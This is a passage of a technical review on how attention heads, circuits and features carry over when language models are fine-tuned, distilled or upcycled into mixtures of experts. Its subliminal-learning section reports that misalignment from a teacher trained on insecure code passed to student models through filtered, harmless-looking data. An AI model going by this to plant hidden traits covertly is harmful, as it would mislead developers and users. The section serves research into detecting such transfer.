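Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in all four models. They replaced the output of each remaining head with its average, but left the feed-forward layers running. Faithfulness here means the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

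| Model | Further training | Full model | The 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored close to zero. When the researchers searched the two arithmetic models again from scratch, they found larger circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original 72. The added heads did the same kinds of work as the old ones.

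The researchers located the improvement with a technique they call cross-model activation patching. Ordinary activation patching takes the activity of a component on one input and inserts it into the same model while it processes another. The cross-model version inserts activity from one model into a different model processing the same input. The researchers ran Goat-7B on a prompt and recorded the outputs of certain heads. They then ran Llama-7B on the same prompt, substituted the recorded outputs for those of its corresponding heads, and let the rest of the model finish the calculation. Patching only the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B to the level of the fine-tuned models. Patching the heads that pass along the position also helped considerably.

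Patching could work only if the old model's later layers could still use signals from the new one. Separately trained models usually lack this compatibility, so the result is good evidence that fine-tuning preserved the format of the signals as well as the heads. It is weaker evidence about which weights improved, because a fetching head's output depends on everything before it in Goat-7B, including the added heads, and patching transfers all of those effects together.

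### Rewiring for arithmetic

Wang and colleagues suspected that such stability was partly due to the choice of tasks, because the original models in earlier studies could already do them. They chose five kinds of problem that Pythia-1.4B did badly on: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, continuing a number sequence, finding least common multiples, and evaluating linear functions. Its accuracy was 16 per cent on sequences and 18 per cent on sums with numbers up to 300. Fine-tuning all the weights raised its accuracy to 92 per cent on sequences and 79 per cent on the sums.

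Their circuits consist of nodes, such as attention heads, and edges, the connections between them. They estimated how much the model's output would change if the signal along each edge came from an altered problem, and kept the 5 per cent of edges with the largest estimated effects. Faithfulness was above 80 per cent on most tasks before and throughout fine-tuning. The exception was addition and subtraction with numbers up to 100, which started at 77.5 per cent.

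These figures look similar to those for the boxes but measure something different, because Prakash and colleagues carried one set of heads from model to model, whereas Wang and colleagues searched for a new circuit at every checkpoint. A high score before fine-tuning shows that the circuit reproduces the original model's behaviour, including its mistakes, but not that the same circuit was still there afterwards.

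A method like this might also find a "circuit" in any network. To check, the researchers altered between 10 and 90 per cent of the problems, searched again, and measured how many edges the old and new circuits shared. Circuits in the original and fine-tuned models were much more stable than those in a randomly initialized network. So Pythia-1.4B processed arithmetic consistently even before fine-tuning, though it usually got the answer wrong.

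In the three tasks highlighted for this comparison, edges changed two to three times as fast as nodes during fine-tuning. Most of the added and deleted edges were in the middle layers, and the earliest layers barely changed. Edges changed faster partly because of how nodes are defined, since a node remains in the circuit as long as any one of its edges does. An edge counts as "added" when its estimated importance rises above a cut-off, because an edge, unlike a head, is not a separate object in the file.

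Even so, the result conflicts with the idea that fine-tuning only adds heads to an existing circuit. Training may strengthen a circuit that already works and rewire one that doesn't, which would reconcile the two. When a circuit is rewired, its heads and layers clearly descend from those in the original model, but it is less clear that the circuit does. If half of its important connections are new, there may be no good way to decide whether it is the old circuit modified or a different one built from the same parts.

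### The same algorithm with different heads

Pretraining changes a model far more than fine-tuning does, and different attention heads can do the same job at different points in it. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in the Pythia family, whose developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model. In one task, the models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is Mary.

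The models solve this in three steps. Some heads detect that John appears twice. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence. There, "name-mover" heads use it to copy the other name, while other heads make the repeated name less likely.

Individual heads did not always keep these functions. In the 160-million-parameter model, a head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Heads that supply the next item in a series, such as the number after 11, help with a different task, and they changed too. The main one, in layer 5, lost this behaviour towards the end of training as a head in layer 11 began to show more of it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady.

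Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads by measuring how much the model relied on each of the three steps at successive checkpoints. For the last step, disrupting the name movers and the heads that suppress the repeated name had more than 70 per cent of the effect of disrupting every head that could have influenced the answer. The shares for the other steps were generally above 50 per cent, and none of the three shares shifted sharply when individual heads changed roles. They ran this check only on the task with the two names and warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

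An algorithm can persist when its heads are replaced because more than one head may be able to fill each role in it. Gradient descent plausibly explains the replacement. The error depends on whether the model produces "Mary", regardless of which head copied the name. If one head contributes less, the error rises, and training strengthens other components that can make up the difference. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models' known tendency to compensate for damaged components also contributes, but they leave the exact mechanism open.

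The head in layer 11 descends from its own earlier state, not from the head in layer 5. The function moved to a head whose ancestors had not done it, or had done less of it. Philosophers who accept stable traits without lineages could still say that the model's later checkpoints inherited the algorithm. But the layer 5 head lost the function even though its line of descent from checkpoint to checkpoint was unbroken.

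### Comparing models feature by feature

Many of the concepts that a language model represents correspond to directions in its activity, spread over many neurons, so comparing heads can miss them. A crosscoder is a tool for comparing these directions in two models. It takes the activity of both models on the same text and learns a shared dictionary of features. Each feature j has one strength fⱼ at a given token but two directions, bⱼ in the base model and cⱼ in the fine-tuned one. Apart from a constant, the crosscoder approximates the two models' activity as

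base ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ bⱼ  and  fine-tuned ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ cⱼ

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the tool to fine-tuning on narrow data, classifies features with the ratio |bⱼ| / (|bⱼ| + |cⱼ|), where the bars denote length. If the two directions are equally long, the ratio is 0.5 and the models share the feature. A ratio near 1 means only the base model has the feature, and a ratio near 0 means only the fine-tuned model has it.

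*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B at a middle layer. The standard crosscoder classified 3,176 features as unique to the chat model, but most of these were also in the base model. The standard training method penalises long directions, so it can shrink a base direction to zero when the base model uses the concept only weakly. The crosscoder can also represent the same concept in the base model with a different combination of features.

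The researchers still found features that seemed specific to the chat model when they used a training method that avoids most of these errors. Some responded to requests that the model should refuse, others to users' false statements or to questions about the model's feelings. These features affected behaviour. The researchers put the base model's activity into the chat model, which made its predictions worse, then added back the features they had ranked as most specific to chat. Over the first few tokens of a reply, the top half of these features closed 50 per cent of the gap with the normal chat model, and the bottom half closed 6 per cent.

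So chat training did more than adjust the strength of old features. But Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to respond to different inputs. They also left largely unexplored the features found only in the base model, which might include concepts that fine-tuning had overwritten. The clearest evidence of parts losing a function therefore comes from pretraining.

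*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of repurposing. The researchers examined a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to reason step by step. This model often backtracks, writing "Wait" and trying another approach. The researchers ran the original Llama on text that the reasoning model had written. They took Llama's average activity in layer 10 shortly before each backtracking passage and subtracted its average over the text in general, which gave them a direction in the original model's activity.

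Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activity made it backtrack more. The direction worked about as well as one computed from the reasoning model, and the two had a similarity of 0.74 on a scale where 1 means identical. Neither direction made the original Llama backtrack. The reasoning model had apparently inherited a representation and came to use it in a new way. Biologists call this kind of change exaptation. Feathers, for example, probably existed before any animal used them to fly.

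Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model. The direction was often active when no backtracking followed, so it can be only one component of the mechanism. Random noise also produced some extra "Waits", though fewer than the direction did.

A larger study, *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026), puts more emphasis on change. It treats a chain of reasoning as a series of switches between hidden states, and compares base and reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models had more sharply differentiated patterns of switching, and transplanting their dynamics into base models improved results on hard problems. The paper concludes that fine-tuning reorganises reasoning globally. This is compatible with the backtracking result, because a model could combine old features in a new sequence. But it means we can learn little about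 how the new model works as a whole from finding an inherited feature in it.

### Applying the four tests

When training continues from earlier weights, the new model's parts clearly descend from the old model's, because each matrix, head and neuron started as the corresponding part of the old model. A developer who kept the checkpoints can trace each part step by step. How closely the new parts resemble the old ones varies more. Attention heads largely kept their functions when developers fine-tuned Llama-7B, but some heads in Pythia lost theirs during pretraining, and circuits can change their connections while keeping most of their nodes.

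None of these experiments directly tests whether variation is inherited, which would require training two versions of a layer on the same data and comparing their descendants. LoRA freezes the original matrices and so preserves every difference between them, although the trained corrections might cancel some of the effects of those differences. When training updates all the weights, the differences should survive if the updates are small compared with them.

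Simple continuation copies every part of the model once, so it fails the test of separate copy number, as the derivatives of Granite 3.1 did. The evolved image classifiers come closer, since a layer whose shape changed left no descendant in the child while its neighbours did. Competition between networks could then favour children that had kept useful layers, but it acted through the accuracy of the whole network, and the changes of shape were random. Net2Net can give one neuron several descendants and its neighbour only one, but it also picks the neurons to split at random. Biologists call random changes in frequency "drift" and distinguish them from selection.

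## Does distillation pass on parts, or only behaviour?

Unlike continued training, distillation teaches the student from the teacher's outputs and need not copy any of the teacher's weights. Companies use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, and sometimes to imitate a competitor's. If the student starts from random weights, none of its layers or heads is copied from the teacher, so it can inherit a part only if training rebuilds it. The teacher's outputs would have to contain enough information about the part, and training would have to produce that part rather than a different one with the same effect on the outputs.

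### The distillation loss

A language model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, give the conversion that developers normally use in distillation:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T)

where fᵢ is the score of token i and T is a "temperature" that the developer chooses. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 87, 12 and 2 per cent. At a temperature of 2, they are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The higher temperature gives the student more information about how the teacher ranks the less likely tokens.

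The distillation loss measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the training inputs:

L = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The distillation loss is zero when the teacher's and student's output probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Its formula doesn't refer to layers, heads or neurons. Rescaling or shuffling the neurons of a feed-forward layer can leave a model's outputs unchanged, so the loss can't distinguish the teacher's arrangement of neurons from others that produce the same outputs.

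To calculate this loss, the developer needs the teacher's probability for every token in its vocabulary, which can contain more than 100,000. Often the developer has only text that the teacher wrote, with one token at each position, and trains the student to predict that token. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, call the two methods soft and hard distillation. If the text is an unfiltered sample at a temperature of 1, both methods push the student in the same direction on average. When the teacher gives "tea" a probability of 60 per cent and "coffee" 40 per cent, about 60 per cent of the samples will contain "tea", and a student trained on enough of them will learn the same proportions. But a single sample contains much less information than the full list of probabilities, and filtering the text can change the proportions.

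### Do students rebuild the teacher's circuits?

Haskins and Adams compared how GPT-2, a 12-layer language model, and its six-layer student DistilGPT2 continue a sequence of numbers scattered among other words. They disabled heads and feed-forward layers in turn, and counted a component as part of the circuit if the model's preference for the right answer fell by at least 20 per cent without it. Both models had heads that helped to find the next number, but one head in the teacher, which attended to earlier mentions of similar items, had no counterpart in the student. The student also relied more heavily on fewer components, some of which combined functions that the teacher divided among several. Two other pairs of models showed similar patterns.

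The student therefore had versions of some of the teacher's parts, but it's harder to tell how it got them. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) notes that developers often start a student from weights derived from the teacher's. In that case, a matching head may be a modified copy rather than a reconstruction. Two models that learn from similar text might also develop similar heads independently.

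In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of a student's starting weights from those of imitation. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then distilled the English-only model into two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students learned to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly, in Korean as well as English. But when they were then trained on Korean text, the student that started from the bilingual weights learned quickly, while the other learned about as slowly as the English-only teacher. The first student's weights had kept something useful for Korean that its outputs no longer showed.

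The researchers also hid an ability in the teacher, using standard "unlearning" methods to suppress the bilingual model's Korean, then distilled it into a student with random weights. The student relearned Korean more slowly than the teacher did, so it had largely failed to inherit whatever the teacher still had for Korean. In a version of the method that needs less compute, the student starts as a copy of the teacher, partly overwritten with random noise. More noise generally makes the hidden ability harder to recover but requires more distillation to repair the damage. Continued training can therefore preserve a part that has no visible effect, while distillation into random weights does not train the student to build one.

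A developer can also train the student to imitate particular parts. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, used the task with objects in boxes, whose circuit Prakash and colleagues had already studied. Their teacher was a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters and the student had three billion. They disabled heads one at a time and paired each student head with the teacher head whose removal left the two models with the most similar accuracy. They then added a term to the loss:

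L = L(answers) + λ Σ (1 − CKA)

where the sum runs over the pairs of heads and λ sets its importance. CKA, or centred kernel alignment, compares activity in two networks even if they differ in size. It is close to 1 when inputs that produce similar activity in one head also produce similar activity in the other.

| How Wadhwa and colleagues trained the student | Whole model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
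| No further training | 72% | 70% |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 78% | 71% |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 77% | 75% |
| Answers plus matching of whole layers | 79% | 78% |
| Answers plus matching of paired heads | 82% | 79% |
| Answers plus matching of randomly paired heads | 63% | 61% |

The teacher scored 85 per cent, and 81 per cent with only its circuit active. Ordinary distillation raised the student's overall accuracy by six points but its circuit-only accuracy by just one, so most of the gain came from changes outside the circuit or depended on them. Matching paired heads improved both scores. Random pairs did poorly, which suggests that the choice of pairs matters. But matching whole layers did almost as well when only the circuit was active, so the evidence that the student inherited the workings of individual heads is weaker than the headline result suggests.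 That evidence is also limited because two heads can be equally important without doing the same job.

### Subliminal learning

Lee and colleagues' randomly initialized students did not inherit their teachers' hidden abilities. But a student with the same starting weights as its teacher can acquire traits that are not apparent in the training data, an effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded replies that broke a strict format, then fine-tuned the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction. The resulting student named owls as its favourite animal much more often than the original model had.

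For comparison, they tested the original model and a student fine-tuned on lists that the model had written without the instruction. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used the same controls with cats and Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. The student of the instructed teacher named cats in 91.1 per cent of 2,000 answers, compared with 3.1 per cent for the original model and 2.9 per cent for the student of the uninstructed teacher. So fine-tuning on numbers does not by itself create a liking for cats. The size of the effect varies. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 67.7 per cent over six runs with the same model (95 per cent confidence interval 49 to 86).

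Cloud and colleagues found the effect with preferences for several animals and trees, and when the training data was computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers. Harmful behaviour also passed to students. One teacher, fine-tuned on insecure code, had become "misaligned" and gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Students trained on its reasoning about maths problems became misaligned too, even though the researchers had kept only correct solutions with acceptable reasoning. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues tried to measure how much of a teacher's altered behaviour passes to the student through harmless data. The ratio reached 0.61 for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.25 to 0.32 for Llama 2 once the change in the teacher passed a threshold.

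The lists might contain some hidden reference to the animal that the filter missed. Cloud and colleagues looked for one by hand and with language models, without success. Better evidence against this explanation comes from students with different base models. Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not those based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because they came from the same checkpoint. Blank and colleagues gave the Qwen2.5-7B teacher's lists to students of different sizes from the same family:

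| Qwen2.5 student | Named cats before training | Named cats after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| 3 billion | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| 7 billion (same model as teacher) | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| 14 billion | 1.4% | 2.1% |

If the numbers contained a generally meaningful code for cats, other members of the family should have been able to learn it too.

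Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits using only the digit outputs. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. Its training included no digit images or labels, but its digit outputs could then classify real digits with more than 50 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Kitkana and Arora repeated the experiment 100 times and got an average accuracy of 55 per cent, with results from 26 to 76 per cent.

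This is possible because both sets of outputs depend on the same hidden layers, so learning digits also changed the teacher's auxiliary outputs. In Li and colleagues' version, the student reached 75 per cent accuracy with shared starting weights and 9.5 per cent with different ones. It still reached 73 per cent when they trained only the hidden layers, but stayed at chance when they trained only the weights of the auxiliary outputs.

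### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small gradient descent step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. The main idea is easy to derive with squared error as the loss.

Write all the starting weights as one long list θ, and suppose that training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount d, to θ + d. For a given set of inputs, the Jacobian J is the table that records how much each output changes per unit change in each weight. To first order, meaning that we ignore effects proportional to the square of d, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by Jd. If the loss is half the squared length of this difference, its slope at the student's starting point is −JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows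 and columns exchanged. Gradient descent goes down the slope, so the student's weights change by

ηJᵀJd

where η is the step size. To check whether this is towards the teacher, we take the inner product with d by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results:

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

A squared length can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change has no first-order effect on the outputs in question. The derivation assumes nothing about what the inputs mean, so it applies to random noise as well as to pictures of digits. If the teacher acquired a trait in one small step of gradient descent, then d points down the slope of the loss for that trait, and the student's step also reduces that loss.

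This argument depends on the shared start. A student with different starting weights would have a different Jacobian, and its outputs would differ for reasons unrelated to d, so imitating the teacher might move it in any direction relative to d.

The guarantee covers the whole list of weights, but not each part separately. For example, an imaginary network might have two weights, a and b, and output a + b. If the teacher's a rises by 2 and its b falls by 1, its output rises by 1. Changing either weight affects the output equally, so the student raises both by the same amount. With a step size of one half, each rises by 0.5, and the student's output matches the teacher's. The student has moved closer to the teacher in a, reducing the gap from 2 to 1.5, but further away in b, increasing the gap from 1 to 1.5. The inner product of the two changes is still positive, at 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) =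 0.5.

If a and b stood for two layers, the student would have inherited the behaviour while one of its layers became less like the teacher's. The same can happen in a network of any size. Let c be the total change in the teacher's outputs and c_P the contribution from the change in part P. To first order, the student's version of P moves towards the teacher's only if c_P · c is positive. These products add up to |c|² over all the parts, so at least one part must move towards the teacher's if c is nonzero. Other parts can move away.

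More varied inputs can remove some of this ambiguity. Suppose a second input to the two-weight network gives the output a − b, and the teacher's change raises this output by 3. If the student learns from both inputs, its weights change in proportion to (4, −2), which is directly towards the teacher's weights. Li and colleagues found that random noise transferred digit recognition better than real pictures of digits did, which they attribute to noise exercising more of the network. Exercising more of the network might also help to reconstruct individual parts, although they did not test this.

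The theorem covers only one training step, but real training takes many. At each step in the MNIST experiment, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of imitation with the direction that would improve digit recognition. The two agreed slightly on 78 per cent of steps, with an average similarity of only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction. This weak agreement still caused the transfer. When the researchers removed the part of each update that pointed towards better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, although the student learned to match the auxiliary outputs just as well.

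The argument also holds only if the teacher stays close to its starting point. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, trained teachers with larger and larger step sizes. At a step size of 0.001, the teacher scored 96 per cent and the student 50. At 0.01, the teacher still scored 95 per cent, but the student scored only 10. The auxiliary outputs contained about as much information about the digits in both cases, so the second student probably did worse because its teacher's weights had moved too far from its own.

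### What carries the trait?

In the main number-list experiment, the teacher likes owls because of an instruction, and its weights are identical to those of the untrained student, so there is no small change d to which the theorem could apply and no altered layer for the student to inherit. Blank and colleagues found a substitute in the steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour. They measured how an instruction to love cats changed the model's activity, on average, while it continued lists of numbers. Fine-tuning on those lists shifted the student's activity in much the same direction.

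When researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activity as it produced the lists, the students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the preference. The vectors also helped to predict which traits would transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector to the original model never made it name the animal, and subliminal learning failed too. Random vectors passed to students just as reliably but produced no recognisable trait. Numbers can transmit a preference without referring to it because a vector that makes a model favour cats also has meaningless side effects on its choice of numbers, and a student with the same weights can reproduce those side effects by adopting the vector.

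Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, agree that meaningless quirks of the weights carry the signal. Adding random noise to the teacher and student's shared weights made transfer 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. But they dispute that the student generally learns a steering vector. When they used a vector at one layer to give the teacher its preference, the student's activity showed a similar vector, most strongly at the same layer. When they used an instruction instead, they found no such match, although the student acquired the preference at least as well.

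Part of this conflict may come from differences in measurement. Hadley and Gultepe obtained their vectors by asking the model about different animals, while Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the instruction. A student trained on an instructed teacher's lists might therefore have learned a vector that Hadley and Gultepe's method would miss. But Hadley and Gultepe also froze the student's weights and trained only a vector at one layer. This worked on lists from steered teachers but failed on lists from instructed ones, which is harder to reconcile with the single-vector account. The two teams mostly used different models, and Blank and colleagues accept that a vector does not explain the whole effect in every setting.

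Blank and colleagues found that subliminal learning in language models required low-rank training, such as LoRA, and an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. But *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) reports that such an optimizer isn't strictly necessary when the teacher has a steering vector. If the outcome depends on the optimizer, the shared weights and the teacher's outputs don't fully determine what the student inherits.

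Steering vectors don't explain the MNIST result. Blank and colleagues tried the nearest equivalent, training only the constants that each layer adds to its activity, and the student's accuracy stayed close to 10 per cent. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) tested which weights the teacher and student need to share by giving the student new random weights in one part of the network at a time. With new hidden layers, transfer was weaker but still occurred if there were enough auxiliary outputs. Transfer even occurred when the student was a different type of network. New weights for the auxiliary outputs severely reduced transfer, and new weights for the digit outputs stopped it.

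Brockers and colleagues propose that the output weights act as a shared code. To match the auxiliary outputs, the student must produce activity in its last hidden layer that resembles the teacher's. The weights to the digit outputs are nearly the same in both networks, so they can then map that activity to the digit. This contradicts Li and colleagues' view that shared starting weights are strictly required. Li and colleagues apparently changed all the starting weights at once, so their control could not show whether the hidden layers or the outputs mattered. Brockers and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on this point, at least for small classifiers with separate sets of outputs.

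Chauhan and Shah's results are consistent with this. Freezing the student's input layer reduced accuracy from 42 to 15 per cent, while freezing its output layer reduced it only to 38. Giving the output layer new random weights ended the transfer. Chauhan and Shah also varied how far apart the two networks' starting weights were, and found that accuracy closely followed the similarity of activity in the second hidden layer. The freezing experiment shows that the input layer had to change, but not that its weights came to resemble the teacher's.

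For language models, the most specific evidence about location comes from Schrodi and colleagues, who found that most of the signal lies in a few "divergence tokens", places in the text where teachers with different preferences would predict different tokens. Excluding these tokens from the loss mostly prevented transfer. Early layers were especially important, and fine-tuning a single early layer was enough for the student to acquire the trait. This is compatible with the steering-vector account, since an early layer could add a vector to the activity that later layers use. But the researchers chose which layer to train, so the result only shows that the student can store the trait there. If the teacher's preference came from an instruction, none of the teacher's layers had stored it.

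So none of these explanations identifies a part that passes from a trained teacher to its student. The best candidates are patterns of activity, such as a steering vector at a particular layer or the representation of digits in a hidden layer. The output weights in the MNIST experiments have a common origin, but the student learned to recognise digits through changes to other weights.

### Distilled parts and the four tests

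When a student starts from random weights, each of its layers descends from its own random starting values. When teacher and student start from the same base model, their corresponding layers are more like siblings than parent and offspring, because both descend from the same layer of the base model. The teacher's outputs do influence the student's layers, so those layers could count as descended from the teacher's in the looser sense in which one bird's song descends from another's. But ordinary distillation doesn't link particular parts of the teacher to particular parts of the student. Circuit distillation comes closer to passing on parts, because each student attention head learns from a particular teacher head.

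Resemblance varies from part to part. DistilGPT2 has counterparts to some of GPT-2's heads but not others, and the two-weight example shows how a part can become less like the teacher's even while the student's behaviour converges on the teacher's. In the MNIST experiments, however, distillation made activity in the hidden layers more alike, even when those layers had no common ancestor.

Hadley and Gultepe's experiment with steered teachers provides the best evidence of inherited variation. They added vectors for different animals to the teachers' activity, and the students developed correspondingly different vectors, which were strongest at the layer where the original had been added. However, the added vectors were not parts that the teachers had learned. A more direct test would be to alter one head in a teacher, distil both versions of the teacher into students that start out identical,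 and check whether the students differ mainly in one corresponding head.

Ordinary distillation fails the test of separate copy number. A teacher may have a thousand students, but each learns from the whole model. If one student head does the work of three teacher heads, it is unclear how many copies of each the student contains. Circuit distillation could change this, because a developer could train many students to imitate one useful circuit and ignore the rest of the teacher. In Wadhwa and colleagues' experiment, the circuit contained only about 11 per cent of the student's attention heads. Such a circuit could gain descendants independently of the rest of its model, if we count a part with similar activity but new weights as a descendant.

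## What happens to copied layers when a model becomes a mixture of experts?

Upcycling copies parts of a model directly, whereas distillation can at best rebuild a part of the teacher in new weights. Upcycling typically makes eight or more copies of a feed-forward layer, but only one of the attention layer next to it. Like the neurons that Net2Net splits, the extra copies start out identical and are useful only if they become different.

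### From one layer to many experts

*Sparse Upcycling* tested the basic method on image classifiers and on T5, a family of language models from Google. A developer takes a trained dense model and does the following:

1. Copy the attention layers, the normalisation layers, and the layers that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers once each.
2. Choose some of the feed-forward layers, usually half, and copy the others once.
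3. Replace each chosen layer with a set of experts, usually 32, that are all exact copies of it.
4. Give each set of experts a router with small random weights, because the dense model has no router to copy.
5. Resume training.

This turned the smallest T5 model in the experiments, with 248 million weights, into a model with 2 billion. The computation needed to run it rose much less, because each token passes through only a few experts.

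The router gives every expert a score for each token, and in the most common design it keeps the few highest scores and converts them into weights. The output for a token x is then a weighted sum over the chosen experts:

y = Σᵢ pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

where pᵢ(x) is the router's weight for expert i. At the start, every expert computes the same function E as the original layer, so the sum becomes

y = (Σᵢ pᵢ(x)) E(x)

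If the weights sum to one, this equals E(x). The new model therefore starts with the same output as the dense model, whichever experts the router chooses (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025, *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*).

In some designs the weights of the chosen experts don't sum to one. If they are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the output is 60 per cent of the original layer's, and dividing each weight by 0.6 corrects this. *Sparse Upcycling* reports that the correction helped image models but not language models. The language models averaged 79.3 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, without the correction and 78.8 with it. The new model apparently doesn't have to match the original exactly at the start, since later training can repair the difference.

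### How identical copies diverge

For example, copying a dense layer with a single weight of 1 gives two experts, E₁(x) = w₁x and E₂(x) = w₂x, whose weights both start at 1. The training data has two tokens, x = 1 with an ideal output of 2 and x = −1 with an ideal output of 0. The dense layer outputs 1 and −1, both too low by 1. It can't improve, because raising its weight would improve the first output but worsen the second, and lowering it would do the reverse.

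With half the squared error as the loss, the slope for each expert's weight is

∂L/∂wᵢ = Σ pᵢ(x)(y − t)x

where t is the ideal output and the sum runs over both tokens. At the start, this works out as pᵢ(−1) − pᵢ(1). If the router gives each expert a weight of 0.5 on both tokens, the slope is zero for both experts and neither changes. With other data the slopes might not be zero, but equal router weights would still make them equal to each other. The two experts would move together and remain, in effect, one layer.

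Now suppose the router gives the first expert a weight of 0.8 on the first token and 0.2 on the second, and gives the second expert the reverse. The slopes are −0.6 and 0.6. With a step size of 0.5, w₁ rises to 1.3 and w₂ falls to 0.7. The mixture's outputs become 1.18 and −0.82, both closer to the ideal. The router can now reduce the loss further by giving more weight to the expert that suits each token. Before this step, changing the router couldn't reduce the loss, because switching between identical experts doesn't change the output.

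Copied experts learn different things only if the weights the router gives them vary from token to token. If the first expert received 0.8 on every token and the second 0.2, their gradients would always point the same way, and they would learn the same thing at different speeds. A random router normally gives different tokens different weights. *Marco-MoE* attributes the poor specialisation of copied experts to their gradients being the same at the start, but the gradients are exactly the same only if the router weights the experts equally.

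### How far exact copies get

In the original 2022 experiments, upcycled T5 models scored 1.5 to 2 points higher on SuperGLUE than their dense originals, after extra training equal to about half of what the originals had received. Improving one image classifier by one percentage point took 13 per cent more training time with upcycling and 58 per cent more without it. A mixture of experts trained from scratch needed about 120 per cent of the dense language model's original training budget to catch up with the upcycled one.

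Inheritance mattered less as training went on. When the researchers gave the experts random weights and copied everything else, the model was worse at first but eventually matched the one with copied experts. *EMO* (2026) similarly reports that copied and random new experts led to nearly the same final loss in a model that grew from 16 to 32 experts during training.

Copying can be a disadvantage when training is long. *Drop-Upcycling* (Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues, 2025) trained several versions of a model with eight experts per layer on 500 billion tokens. The version whose experts started as exact copies averaged 37.4 on 12 tasks in Japanese and English, while a version whose experts started entirely random, but whose attention layers came from the dense model, averaged 38.9.

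One likely reason is that the copies stay too similar. *DeRS* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined a model for text and images that had been fine-tuned after each chosen layer was copied to make four experts. Each expert still had a cosine similarity of more than 0.999 to the original layer and to the other experts. For two weight vectors of equal length, this means they differ by less than 5 per cent of that length. Small differences can still matter a lot, so the researchers also tried replacing the separate experts with one shared layer and a tiny correction for each expert. This version had an average score of 61.1, compared with 60.8 for the separate experts, and added 1.1 million weights to the dense model instead of 2.5 billion.

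Mixtral's experts, which Lo and colleagues measured, differ much more from one another. If Mistral AI did make them by copying, the copies must have changed far more, perhaps through longer training or deliberate modification.

The dense model's own training may also affect how easily its copies diverge. Liew and colleagues trained dense models on D₁ tokens and the upcycled models on a further D₂, and found that the loss followed

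L = A D₁^(−α₁) D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + C

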